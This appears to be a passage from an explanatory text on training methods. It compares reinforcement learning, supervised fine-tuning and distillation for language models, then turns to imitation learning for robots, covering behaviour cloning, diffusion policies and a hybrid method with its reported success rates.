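Without the initial fine-tuning, the models' output was too irregular for reinforcement learning to work, so the paper doesn't show that developers can do without imitation. DeepSeek-R1-Zero didn't need such a stage, so whether it is necessary probably depends on the base model.

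*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for the explanation in the training data. Reinforcement learning of the kind DeepSeek used effectively filters its data, because questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong have no effect on training. Supervised fine-tuning weights every example equally, including those that are too easy or too hard. The paper proposes filtering the fine-tuning examples to close the gap in generalization. It also notes that for small models, copying a stronger model can produce better reasoning than reinforcement learning.

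The source of the copied answers helps reconcile these findings. In Alibaba's comparison, the student imitated teachers that had learned by reinforcement learning, so it benefited from their trial and error without repeating it, much as AlphaGo Zero's network benefited from a search by copying its results. Distillation also trained the student on its own text, which plain fine-tuning doesn't do. Both comparisons show that a model can acquire, by copying, some of what another model has already learned from a check. They don't show that copying a fixed set of answers is as good as learning from a check directly.

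### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

DeepSeek describes reinforcement learning as a source of new reasoning abilities. Others argue that it mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do after pretraining. Alibaba's figures give some support to the second view. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on AIME 2024 from 55.0 to 67.6, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts stayed at 90.0% on that test and 83.3% on AIME 2025.

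Some arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose a model solves a problem once in every 50 attempts. It has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, so the problem will usually count as one that the model can solve. The chance is 28% in the 16 attempts that DeepSeek's method allows at a time, so training will soon find a correct solution and make it more common. If the model solves the problem only once in a million attempts, the chance of a correct answer in 16 falls to about 1 in 60,000, and training is unlikely to find anything to reward.

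However, Alibaba's evidence is thin. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, and the starting model had already solved 27 from 2024 and 25 from 2025, which left little room for improvement. Alibaba concluded that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, had expanded the model's potential, but distillation added only one solved problem in each year. Answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random 64 times would have about a 6% chance of getting a given problem right at least once.

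The arithmetic also treats each problem separately, but learning to solve easier problems may make a correct solution to a harder one less rare, so that later training can find and reward it. Comparing the finished model with its starting point on much harder problems, with many more attempts, would be a better test of this than AIME.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as an existing ability. TD-Gammon's network started with random weights. Even a random player has some chance of making the best move on every turn of a game, but that doesn't mean the untrained network could already play like a champion. An ability counts as existing only if the model shows it in a practical number of attempts, and by that standard self-play clearly gave TD-Gammon a new one. Whether further training does the same for language models may depend on how long it lasts and how hard the problems are.

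The experiments by Li and colleagues fit either view. Reinforcement learning had given the 7-billion-weight model something that its original training hadn't, and that its student could learn. This might have been a new method, or just more consistent use of one it already had.

### Robots trained on demonstrations

Robot developers also start with imitation, often of two kinds. A vision-language-action model usually includes networks already trained on pictures and text from the web. These help the robot recognise objects and understand instructions, but as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a robot that recognises a new cup doesn't necessarily know how to grip it. To learn that, it needs demonstrations. A person typically teleoperates the robot, controlling its arm from a distance, while a computer records what the robot senses and the commands it receives.

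*Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy for a robot hand. The policy takes as input the positions of points on the surfaces around the hand, the state of the robot's joints, and the forces on its fingertips. Each of the five fingertips has 120 sensors that measure force in three directions, for a total of 1,800 force readings. The policy predicts actions in chunks.

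Continuous actions cause a problem that language models don't have. Suppose half the demonstrators avoid an obstacle by steering 20 cm to the left and the other half by steering 20 cm to the right. Behaviour cloning with squared error gives a policy that goes straight ahead a penalty of 20², or 400, on every demonstration. A policy that always goes left has no error on half the demonstrations and an error of 40 cm on the other half, so its average penalty is 800. Training therefore favours the average of two good actions, which hits the obstacle. In the flight simulator, averaging helped because it removed a pilot's random errors.

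One solution is to limit the robot's movements to a fixed set of steps, such as 5 cm left or 10 cm left, and treat them as tokens. The network can then give left and right a probability of one half each, as a language model would, but its movements become less precise. Another solution is a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into an action, so that different noise leads to different actions. This keeps the precision, but if the network draws new noise for each chunk, it may start going left and then switch to the right.

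Lei and colleagues combine the two. Their system first sorts the recorded chunks into a small number of types, such as "lift and fold" or "lift and rotate". One network picks the likeliest type for the current situation, and another works out the exact movement. Always picking the likeliest type has the same effect as lowering a language model's temperature, and makes the robot less likely to change its mind halfway. These are the average success rates on 18 simulated tasks:

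| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning (BC-H) | 15% |
| Diffusion Policy | 30% |
| DP3, a later diffusion policy | 51% |
| FlowPolicy, which also starts from noise | 51% |
| Lei and colleagues' method | 72% |

On the five hardest tasks from one of the collections, their method succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 37% for the next best. The researchers were testing their own method, so other groups may find a smaller advantage. But the range from 15% to 72% shows that the way a network represents the demonstrators' choices matters a great deal. Even in simulation, the best method failed more than a quarter of the time.

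Reinforcement learning could in principle make up the difference, as it does for language models, but a robot's attempts take much more time and labour. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from 512 answers in each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. At one minute per attempt, a single robot working without a break would need ten years to make that many. Gao and colleagues add that real attempts wear out equipment and often need somebody to put everything back. A failed attempt can also damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue.

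This makes imitation more important for robots than for language models. A robot that already succeeds half the time after learning from demonstrations will get useful rewards from its first few attempts, while one that moves at random might never pick up the cup. Developers can also let robots practise in simulation, where many attempts are easy to run, or collect a person's corrections, as in DAgger.

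Training also requires a way to tell whether an attempt has succeeded. For a mathematics problem, a program can compare the answer with the correct one. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot told to find a cup, wash it and put it away. The robot may copy every washing movement and still leave the cup dirty. It can't learn from that failure unless a person or a sensor checks whether the cup is clean.
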